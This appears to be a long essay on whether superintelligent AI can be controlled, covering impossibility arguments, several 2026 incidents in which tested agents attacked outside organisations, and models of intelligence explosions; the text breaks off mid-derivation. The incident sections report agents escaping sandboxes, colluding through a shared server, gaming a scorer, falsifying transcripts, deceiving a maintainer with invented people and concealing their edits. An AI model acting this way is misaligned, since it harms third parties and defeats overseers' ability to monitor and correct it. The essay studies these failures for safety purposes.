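The theorem also does not prevent people from proving that a particular program is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Engineers have even proved that an operating system does what its designers specified. Alfonseca and colleagues also rely on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. CSER points out that this theorem, too,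 is about deciding whether arbitrary programs have the property.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, conclude that developers should build systems from parts already proved safe instead of trying to check arbitrary systems. A neural network that performs a fixed number of operations always finishes, so one could in theory test it on all 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs of *L* bits. This is infeasible in practice because a message of 1,000 characters has about 8,000 bits, and 2<sup>8,000</sup> has more than 2,400 digits.

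They suggest a filter as a more practical option. A second program, the judge, examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system therefore never produces an output the judge would reject, whatever the network computes. But this prevents harm only if the judge can recognise harm, and nobody knows how to write a judge that can. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether it harms people to insult them, lie to them or trespass on their property. Alfonseca and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that somebody has already written perfect control rules in code, so their theorem does not address the difficulty of writing those rules, which may be the biggest practical obstacle.

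One objection to formal verification is that it works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, while a superintelligence that helped with epidemics or climate change would need the whole world as its input. This is a good objection to proving that everything such a system does will turn out well, but it is weaker against narrower proofs, such as a proof that the system can send messages through only one channel.

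Fox disputes Alfonseca and colleagues' use of Rice's theorem, because the theorem covers only what a program outputs, not how it works. Two programs might give identical outputs even though one briefly writes a secret into memory where somebody could read it. By Fox's definition, only the other program is contained, so Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether a general test for containment could exist, though he suspects that none could. His objection also doesn't affect the halting argument for harm as Alfonseca and colleagues define it.

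### Systems that rewrite themselves

A system undergoing recursive self-improvement may change after people have verified it. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people could in principle check one fixed system on fixed hardware, though the check might take impossibly long. He represents self-modification as a rule that turns each version of a system into the next. Using Rice's theorem, he proves that for a broad class of these rules, no algorithm can always determine whether a version and its successor have the same safety status. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

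This conclusion goes further than the proof. The theorem covers safe and unsafe versions together, but overseers want to know what happens to a version they have already found safe. In his example of such a rule, every successor is unsafe, so overseers could correctly predict failure every time.

Other rules do cause the problem he describes. Suppose "safe" means answering one particular question correctly, and each new version answers that question the way the old version would have answered a different one. Knowing that the old version was safe then doesn't help, and no general method could determine the new version's answer in every case.

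Gumbau Mezquita describes two ways around the problem. Overseers can permit only a small set of modifications, chosen so that the theorem doesn't apply, or they can stop the system after each change and check it again. If they let it keep running while they check, an unverified version is acting. Both precautions would slow a capability jump, so a developer in a hurry might drop them.

### Whether a superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition

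Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, thinks the answer follows from what the words mean. In shortened form, his argument is:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than every human.
2. To control a superintelligence is to limit what it can do.
3. Anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do must be at least as intelligent as it is.
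4. If humans controlled a superintelligence, some human would therefore be at least as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the first premise.

The argument depends almost entirely on its third premise, which isn't part of the definition of superintelligence. Rudnick himself mentions a fungus that makes infected ants climb a plant and bite down on a leaf. The fungus is less intelligent than the ant, so control doesn't always require greater intelligence. He replies that his premise covers only superintelligences and that something about them is different, though he admits he doesn't know exactly what.

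He supports this mainly with an analogy to chess. Nobody can beat AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, in a fair game without being at least as good at chess. In the contest for control, he says, the only rules are the laws of physics, so the more intelligent side wins. But the laws of physics don't require a fair starting position. A beginner with a queen and a rook could beat AlphaZero if it had only a king. People also start with an advantage over the machine, because they build it, own its power supply and decide what to connect it to. How large that advantage is and how long it would last are empirical questions that a definition can't settle.

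Rudnick also cites an experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a text chat and tried to persuade a human guard to let it out. He succeeded in three of five trials, by Fox's count. This is a good reason not to rely on one guard, but it shows only that people might fail to confine a system, not that confinement is logically impossible.

Rudnick considers two further counterexamples. Developers might give a system a goal that it keeps as it becomes superintelligent, or the superintelligence might agree to their limits. He dismisses both as "insignificant" control because, he argues, significant control must last as long as the system does. A cosmic ray could flip a bit and change the goal, and the system could withdraw its consent. By this standard, a prison that held someone securely for forty years had no significant control over him if its walls might have collapsed. Haider's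 *The Impossibility of AI Containment* similarly defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, which is so strict that the conclusion that control is unattainable is unsurprising.

### Aguirre's three arguments

Aguirre's case depends less on definitions, although he sets a high standard for control, with five properties. He first argues that control is adversarial because the overseers' restrictions frustrate the system's goals. If the system is faster, more capable and better at strategy than its overseers, he expects its initial constraints to fail, whatever they are.

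This argument applies to any superintelligence that has goals that conflict with its overseers' and some means of pursuing them. It doesn't apply to one that accepts correction, because such a system isn't an opponent, but nobody yet knows how to make a system accept correction reliably. As in the chess analogy, a strong enough starting position could also make up for the overseers' lower intelligence. Aguirre has a better case than Rudnick here because the contest would go on for years and a single escape might be enough to defeat the overseers.

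His second argument is meant to hold even if the superintelligence is perfectly aligned. He compares its human overseers to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of the company. A superintelligence would make more decisions than people could follow, for reasons too complicated for them to understand. The overseers would have to either approve decisions they didn't understand or delay everything.

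A superintelligence is by definition far more capable than people, so the difference in depth would exist however carefully people built it. Developers could reduce the difference in speed by running the system slowly or making it wait for permission before large decisions, but they would lose much of the benefit they built it for. The argument shows that people would struggle to direct and correct a superintelligence, but not that they would be unable to stop it.

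Aguirre's third argument is that competition erodes safeguards. Developers race each other, customers gain by delegating more to AI systems, and the systems may spread beyond anyone's reach. Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes a handful of very large private companies racing to build AI with at least human-level general ability. Unlike the gap in depth, the race comes from how AI is developed today, so one careful project without rivals would avoid most of this problem, though it would still face the other two.

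Aguirre allows one exception to his pessimism. People might in theory control a superintelligence if they used formally verified systems, developed them with extreme care and expanded their capabilities gradually. They could start with a system whose limits they had proved, add one ability, and prove the limits again before adding the next. This is consistent with the mathematics because developers would build particular programs instead of trying to check arbitrary ones, which is impossible. But they would have to reverse most of their current priorities. Capability could also rise no faster than people could produce and check the proofs, so a rapid capability jump of the usual kind would rule out this approach.

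AI systems could perhaps write the proofs themselves. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a scheme in which a system must attach a proof of safety to each action before taking it. Checking a proof can be quick even when finding it was hard, but the system could not take safe actions whose proofs were too complex.

### Drexler's superintelligent services

The engineer Eric Drexler questions whether anyone needs to build a superintelligent agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that people could get the benefits from many AI services, each with a bounded task, a limited budget and an end point. To design a power station, for example, several systems might propose plans and others might look for faults. People would then choose a plan and assign other systems to carry out its parts. Each system could be far better than people at its task without having a long-term goal of its own.

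If Drexler's proposal worked, it would answer much of Aguirre's first argument, because there would be no single opponent with plans for the future. It also shows that the impossibility arguments often assume one particular design. The proposal doesn't depend on capability rising slowly, because Drexler includes AI research among the services.

One objection is that people want agents. An agent that runs a company's deliveries is more useful than a service that recommends routes and waits, and developers already sell agents. Turning such a service into an agent may take little work. Melo and colleagues note that a language model that is guaranteed to finish can lose that guarantee when somebody puts it in a loop and lets it act on its own output.

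People would also have to choose between plans they couldn't fully understand. They could ask other AI systems to criticise the plans, but those systems might have the same faults as the planners or cooperate with them. Drexler proposes using systems with different training and limiting what they can communicate to each other. That should make collusion harder, but it doesn't help if every system makes the same unintentional mistake.

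### Belrose and Pope's case that AI is easy to control

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that developers have more power over an AI system than anyone has over a person. Developers can read and change every weight in a neural network, test the system in thousands of invented situations and erase its memory afterwards. Parents have nothing like these tools, yet most children grow up with broadly acceptable values. Belrose and Pope also expect training to remove any secret plot, because the parts of the network that maintain it could do more useful work.

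Yampolskiy quotes a similar view from the researcher Tobias Baumann, who stresses that developers are free to choose an artificial agent's structure and goals. Baumann estimated the chance of successful alignment, in a narrow sense, at about 80% after adjusting for the views of more pessimistic people. Yampolskiy replies that such estimates are personal opinions, but he thinks those who call control impossible are no more rigorous.

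The chief weakness in Belrose and Pope's argument is that having access to a network's weights doesn't mean understanding them. Training also directly corrects only behavior that lowers the score, so it would not directly correct a system that behaves well whenever it is scored but badly in some situation nobody tests. The comparison with children is also less reassuring for a superintelligence, since no child grows up to be far more capable than all adults combined.

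A commenter on *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* objects that people could have no direct insight into the mind of anything more intelligent than themselves. This is probably too strong, because a researcher can measure parts of a network without being as capable as the whole. The commenter also thinks that those who say alignment is possible should have to prove it. The tools Belrose and Pope describe give developers a considerable advantage while a system stays on their own computers, but developers could not use most of those tools on a copy running elsewhere.

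## How well control holds with the systems of 2026

Developers' power to inspect and stop an AI system helps only if they notice that something is wrong. In 2026, two leading developers and a government institute discovered days or months late that models they were testing had attacked real organisations or people on the internet. The attacks happened during cybersecurity tests, in which evaluators tell a model to break into a computer to measure how dangerous it could be. The evaluators had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour.

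### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

In September, Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of four incidents involving four Claude models and seven test runs. In each run, the model had to find a piece of secret text on a machine belonging to a fictional organisation. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, and Anthropic believed this, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

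Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target and attacked it. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task but had no way to do so, and then broke into outside systems.

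The models were confined only by a supposed lack of internet access, which nobody had verified. The control loop then failed at sensing, because Anthropic kept records of every run but nobody had examined them for such incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. The search missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January and came to light only in August. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything.

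The runs had finished long before then, so Anthropic could no longer stop them. The repository's own security software had removed the malicious code after about an hour.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Opus 4.7's fault was instead to assume that the exercise included the company, which it recognised was real. It attacked much less often when the researchers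 added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic also checked whether its newer safeguards would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught them reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it relied on the model's mistaken conclusion that the targets were simulated. Overseers who judge an agent by its own account of what it is doing can evidently repeat the agent's mistakes.

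### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents got past the barrier meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had run each agent in a separate environment with no direct route to the internet, but the agents shared an internal server that supplied them with software. They used it to leave messages for one another and exploited flaws in it to get online.

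Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of those had joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

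The agents tried to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. They assumed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but it didn't, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs, so the control loop failed mainly at the decision step:

- **26 May:** around this date, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet.
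- **27 June:** an alert led responders to the cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- **5 July:** responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared server. They took it offline and fixed the flaw, and testing resumed two days later.
- **8 July:** agents got online again through a different flaw.

OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the agents' communication was. One part of the company had information that another part needed, and a map of the control structure should expose that kind of gap. The repair also addressed only one route out, although the agents were looking for any route they could find.

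OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had got back online, and concerned an attack on OpenAI's own research systems. The next day, the company connected it to the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had shut the agents out on 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew they had been there.

OpenAI did regain control. It stopped the tests, deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and began rebuilding a group of compromised machines. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of research models, but they later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. The missed version shows that an off switch is of limited use when a company doesn't know where all copies of its models are running.

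Some of the evidence is also unreliable. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the scorer. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated aim was to trick the scorer, not people. However, one agent did submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a false, harmless-sounding description. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them.

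### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

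AISI had confined the agents to virtual machines, which kept them away from its other systems. It had placed no comparable limit on what they could do to outsiders, and had not told them what they must not do online. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models, and says it was too slow to reconsider as capabilities advanced. A capability jump would leave evaluators less time to revisit such judgements.

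The activity began on 25 July, and an alert about unusual network traffic exposed it on the morning of 28 July. Staff regained control by ending every run within an hour of the alert, but they had no monitor designed to watch the agents during the test.

### How serious the incidents were

None of the three organisations rated its incidents on Stix and colleagues' scale of severity and persistence, but doing so gives roughly these results:

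| Case | Severity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four incidents | Low nationally, though serious for the victims, who lost credentials and data | Low, since each run ended after about 10 to 34 hours of work |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Higher, with intrusions into both companies' systems | Moderate, since agents got out again after a repair |
| AISI | Low, with no known harm | Low, since staff ended the runs within an hour of the alert |

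All of these incidents count as deviations, the mildest of the scale's three degrees. The Hugging Face attack comes closest to a bounded loss of control because it was harder to contain, but its known damage is far below that of a national emergency. The scale understates how serious Anthropic's incidents were, because those runs would have been easy to stop but nobody knew they needed stopping.

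These incidents provide little evidence about the resistance to shutdown seen in experiments, because the agents' overseers mostly failed to intervene in time. After Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked and simply waited.

More capable agents could do greater damage during a similar delay. OpenAI's agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level access across several parts in under 13 hours. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even if it ran for a long time. Training may have contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI found that one of the research model's training runs had sometimes rewarded it for getting round restrictions, and that the model did this more often as the run went on.

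Newer models will not necessarily be harder to control. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models caused harm only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation. In the same kind of test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make attacks on outside infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

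Nobody can estimate from these cases how often a more capable system would escape control. The evaluators had told the models to hack something and had removed the models' usual safeguards, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. Any incidents that nobody detected are also missing from the record.

Developers may soon watch each agent less closely. Piper (2026) argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand most of their AI research to AI systems, and that there isn't enough human attention to monitor them all. Human attention was already scarce in the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI.

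### What the experimental evidence supports

Experiments can test for dangerous behaviour before it causes an incident. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean that loss of control is unlikely.

They judged each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, a model may seem to know it is being tested when it has only memorised similar text. Content validity means that the test covers the whole property, and external validity means that the result would hold outside the experiment.

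Three of the reviewers rated each study separately on all three, as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. One "insufficient" rating made a study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, mostly cautionary ratings made it "weakly" plausible or implausible, depending on the study's findings, and mostly reasonable ratings made it "highly" plausible or implausible. A striking demonstration of deception in an artificial setting could therefore count as weak evidence even if nobody doubted that the model produced the deceptive text.

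The results for the eight properties were:

- **Weakly plausible:** strategic deception, reward hacking (getting a high score in an unintended way), goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, self-preservation and agency, which here covers autonomy, generality and the complexity of a system's goals.
- **Weakly implausible:** situational awareness, meaning a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances.
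- **Speculative:** autonomous replication, meaning that a system copies itself without human help. The two studies of it pointed in opposite directions.

No study had high external validity. For the most dangerous properties, this may be unavoidable, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape and copy itself might let it do so. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured dramatic positive findings, yet the evidence still supported only a weak verdict.

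The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it includes none of the models involved in the 2026 incidents. It also leaves out passive loss of control, such as governments and companies becoming dependent on AI.

The incidents provide some of the realistic evidence that the experiments lacked. OpenAI's agents reward hacked on a large scale, and an agent in AISI's tests deceived real people without being instructed to. Mythos 5's confusion about whether it was on the real internet is consistent with the doubts about situational awareness, but it also shows that a model can be dangerous because it misjudges its situation. The incidents provide much less evidence about self-preservation or replication. Anthropic found no instance of Claude copying itself out of the test environment in its first three cases.

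### Whether the agents "went rogue"

News of the incidents started an argument about whether the models had escaped human control or people had set up the tests badly. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called the attack a "rogue AI incident" in which agents escaped OpenAI's control. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* went further, drawing on a podcast interview with Stuart Russell, the computer scientist behind the coffee robot example. Russell describes a "loss-of-control transition" after which people "no longer have a say in what happens".

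Gardels writes that AI has crossed this threshold, but Russell's quoted claim is more cautious. Russell describes an earlier transition, when the time left before loss of control becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. He says most people he talks to think this earlier point has passed. Their view is a forecast about two uncertain dates, which the Hugging Face attack can't confirm. The attack also didn't meet Russell's description of the later transition, in which a system achieves its objectives whatever they are. Hugging Face locked the agents out, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign by 13 July that the agents had found the general method of cheating they wanted.

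Other writers put the responsibility on people. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points to the misconfiguration and says, "The cause was not a model deciding to break out." Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". Kervin (2026), in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, stresses that nobody had told OpenAI's models not to hack a startup. The legal news service Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt.

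Bad configuration explains how the agents in Anthropic's tests reached the internet, but it explains what they did there less well. It doesn't explain how the other agents got online, since AISI deliberately allowed internet access and OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier. Kervin's title is also too strong. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly restricted each agent to one specified weakness in its assigned target, and that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. At least one agent refused, and a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes its reasoning, in which it called the activity malicious, and suggests that people honour such agents by name.

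"Rogue" is misleading too if it implies that the agents had their own ambitions. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents. OpenAI's agents are a slightly harder case, because some risked failing their own tasks to help others cheat, but they were still trying to pass the test. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier uses a better term, "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way that nobody wanted.

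Researchers could help settle the argument by repeating the tests with solvable tasks, clear limits and a correct description of the network. If the harmful behaviour disappeared, bad configuration would be the better explanation. The evidence so far is mixed. Clues about authorisation restrained Opus 4.7, while Mythos 5 needed unambiguous proof that its targets were real. In AISI's tests, some prompts misled the agent into thinking it could not succeed within the rules, but it also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

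Researchers could also let an agent finish its task, or tell it that its score no longer counts, and see whether it keeps the access it gained. If it gave up the access, it would look like an overzealous test-taker. If it hid the access from its overseers or used it to avoid correction, it would be much closer to what people mean by "rogue". METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

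Whether people had control doesn't depend on the agents' motives. OpenAI could still stop its agents in July, but for 11 days it was not directing or correcting them, because it didn't know what they were doing.

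## How fast a jump could be, and how fast overseers can respond

In July 2026, OpenAI took 11 days to find out that its agents had got back online. If AI systems improve slowly, a remedy that would have worked on the first day of such a delay will probably still work on the eleventh, but it may not if their abilities multiply within a week. Control during a capability jump therefore depends on how fast the jump is and how long overseers take to notice a problem, decide what to do and act.

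### Growth equations

Researchers often model recursive self-improvement with an equation in which capability grows at a rate that depends on its present level:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here *A* is some measure of AI capability, *k* sets the pace, and *r* determines how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If *r* is 0, there is no feedback and capability rises in a straight line. If *r* is between 0 and 1, growth speeds up but stays slower than exponential. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the equation predicts infinite capability at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

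To find that date, rearrange the equation to get the time needed for each small gain, *dA*/(*kA<sup>r</sup>*), and add up these times from the starting level *A*<sub>0</sub> to infinity:

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{kA^r} = \frac{A_0^{\,1-r}}{k(r-1)}$$

The sum is finite only if *r* is above 1. If *A*<sub>0</sub> is 1 and *k* is 1 per year, the singularity comes after 1/0.5 = 2 years when *r* is 1.5, and after 1/0.2 = 5 years when *r* is 1.2. Capability on the way there would be:

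| | After 1 year | After 1.8 years | After 1.98 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| *r* = 1 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| *r* = 1.2 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 12.4 |
| *r* = 1.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

After a year, the four cases still look fairly similar, even though the last is halfway to its singularity. An overseer with a year of slightly noisy data could easily mistake one for another.

Real capability would stop following the equation before it became infinite, because something would run out, but the equation could still describe a long stretch of growth before then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains where *r* might come from, using an economic model of research in which *A* is the efficiency of AI software. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run on the same chips. This multiplies research output by 2<sup>*λ*</sup>, where *λ*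 is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides the rate of progress by 2<sup>*β*</sup>. The exponent is then *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, so growth heads for a singularity if the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty (*λ* > *β*). For example, *λ* = 0.7 and *β* = 0.5 give *r* = 1.2.

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues from several laboratories and universities estimated how fast this feedback might be. The group included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) warns that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Dong (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the warning draws on historical data from three areas of AI research,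 which suggest "returns to research effort" of roughly 1.2 to 1.9. The feedback accelerates when this number is above 1, as it does with the exponent *r*, but the two numbers measure different things. If such returns continued after full automation, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

### Why the generation time matters

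Recursive self-improvement happens in rounds, although the growth equation treats it as continuous. People or AI systems have to design, train and deploy each new system before it can help build the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that improvement in rounds can't produce a singularity as long as the generation time, the time one round takes, can't fall below some minimum. Only a finite number of rounds then fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount of improvement.

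Growth can still be faster than any exponential while capability stays finite on every date. Suppose each round takes a month and squares the system's capability, starting from 2. The next four systems reach 4, 16, 256 and 65,536.

A singularity requires the time per generation to approach zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. In a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the researchers are AIs running on the computers they are improving. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one year because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the one after takes six months. As the doublings continue, the total time approaches four years. If the doublings instead took 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, their lengths would still approach zero, but the total time would grow without limit, so there would be no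 singularity.

In practice, one round of AI improvement can take anywhere from seconds to decades. An agent can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, a better pre-training method takes months, and a new way of etching chips can take decades to develop. The fastest kinds of improvement probably run out soon if nothing else about the system changes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore suggests that growth might start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI takes over the work, settle into a much faster exponential, and then level off.

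That is only mildly reassuring for overseers. Even without a singularity, automation that made research ten times faster would produce a decade of progress every year.

### What could slow it down

Chan and colleagues don't treat an explosion as certain. In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) lists the obstacles they consider: limited computing power, work that is hard to automate, diminishing returns, and long training runs.

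Computing power limits both the number of automated researchers and the experiments they can run. In the Forethought podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss discoveries whose benefits appear only in large models, such as the transformer, the network design behind most language models. If a million automated researchers share a fixed stock of chips, each can run only small experiments and might discard a design as important as the transformer because it looked mediocre in a small model. They also discuss whether a shortage of training data could stop an intelligence explosion, which Davidson doubts.

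Work that people still do also limits the speedup, an effect known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI does 80% of the work instantly and people do the other 20% at their old speed, the whole process becomes only five times faster. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its staff can't review code as fast as AI now produces it. Code review is also one way people find out what their systems are doing, so a company that removes this bottleneck to speed up research may give up some control.

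Chan and colleagues think the feedback could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate, but they call the evidence preliminary. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. It adds that new data may not settle the dispute, because the two sides interpret data using different assumptions about how AI research works.

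### How much AI research has accelerated

According to internal data in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, which the company also thinks is somewhat high.

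Estimating research progress from lines of code requires assumptions. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers if each line is as good and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

Claude has improved fastest at tasks where someone else sets the goal. For example, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

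Judgement about what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had pursued an unproductive approach and asked models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time. The models are useful for catching mistakes but don't yet match good human judgement.

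People are also supervising less of the work closely. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. Lermen (2026) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and co-author of the paper, has given a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

These figures come from the company itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an outside estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached the estimate. Staff equivalent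 to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

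METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. A new kind of model can also accelerate progress without any self-improvement. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it mainly to reasoning models. The capabilities of these models have improved two to three times as fast as those of other models.

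Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. That check would have helped show whether safety research was keeping up.

A doubled pace is a serious acceleration but well short of an explosion. AI by itself still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

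### The longest delay overseers can afford

Control theory, the mathematics of steering things, gives a limit on how slowly a controller can respond. Suppose an error *x*, meaning the distance between what a system does and what people want, grows by itself at a rate *a*. Overseers push back in proportion to the error, with strength *c*, but they act on what they observed a time *d* earlier:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x(t) - c\,x(t-d)$$

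They can keep the error under control only if *a* × *d* is less than 1. A rough argument shows why. If the error changes slowly, the old observation *x*(*t* − *d*) is about equal to the present error minus its growth since then, *x* − *d*(*dx*/*dt*). Substituting this into the equation gives

$$(1 - cd)\frac{dx}{dt} = (a - c)\,x$$

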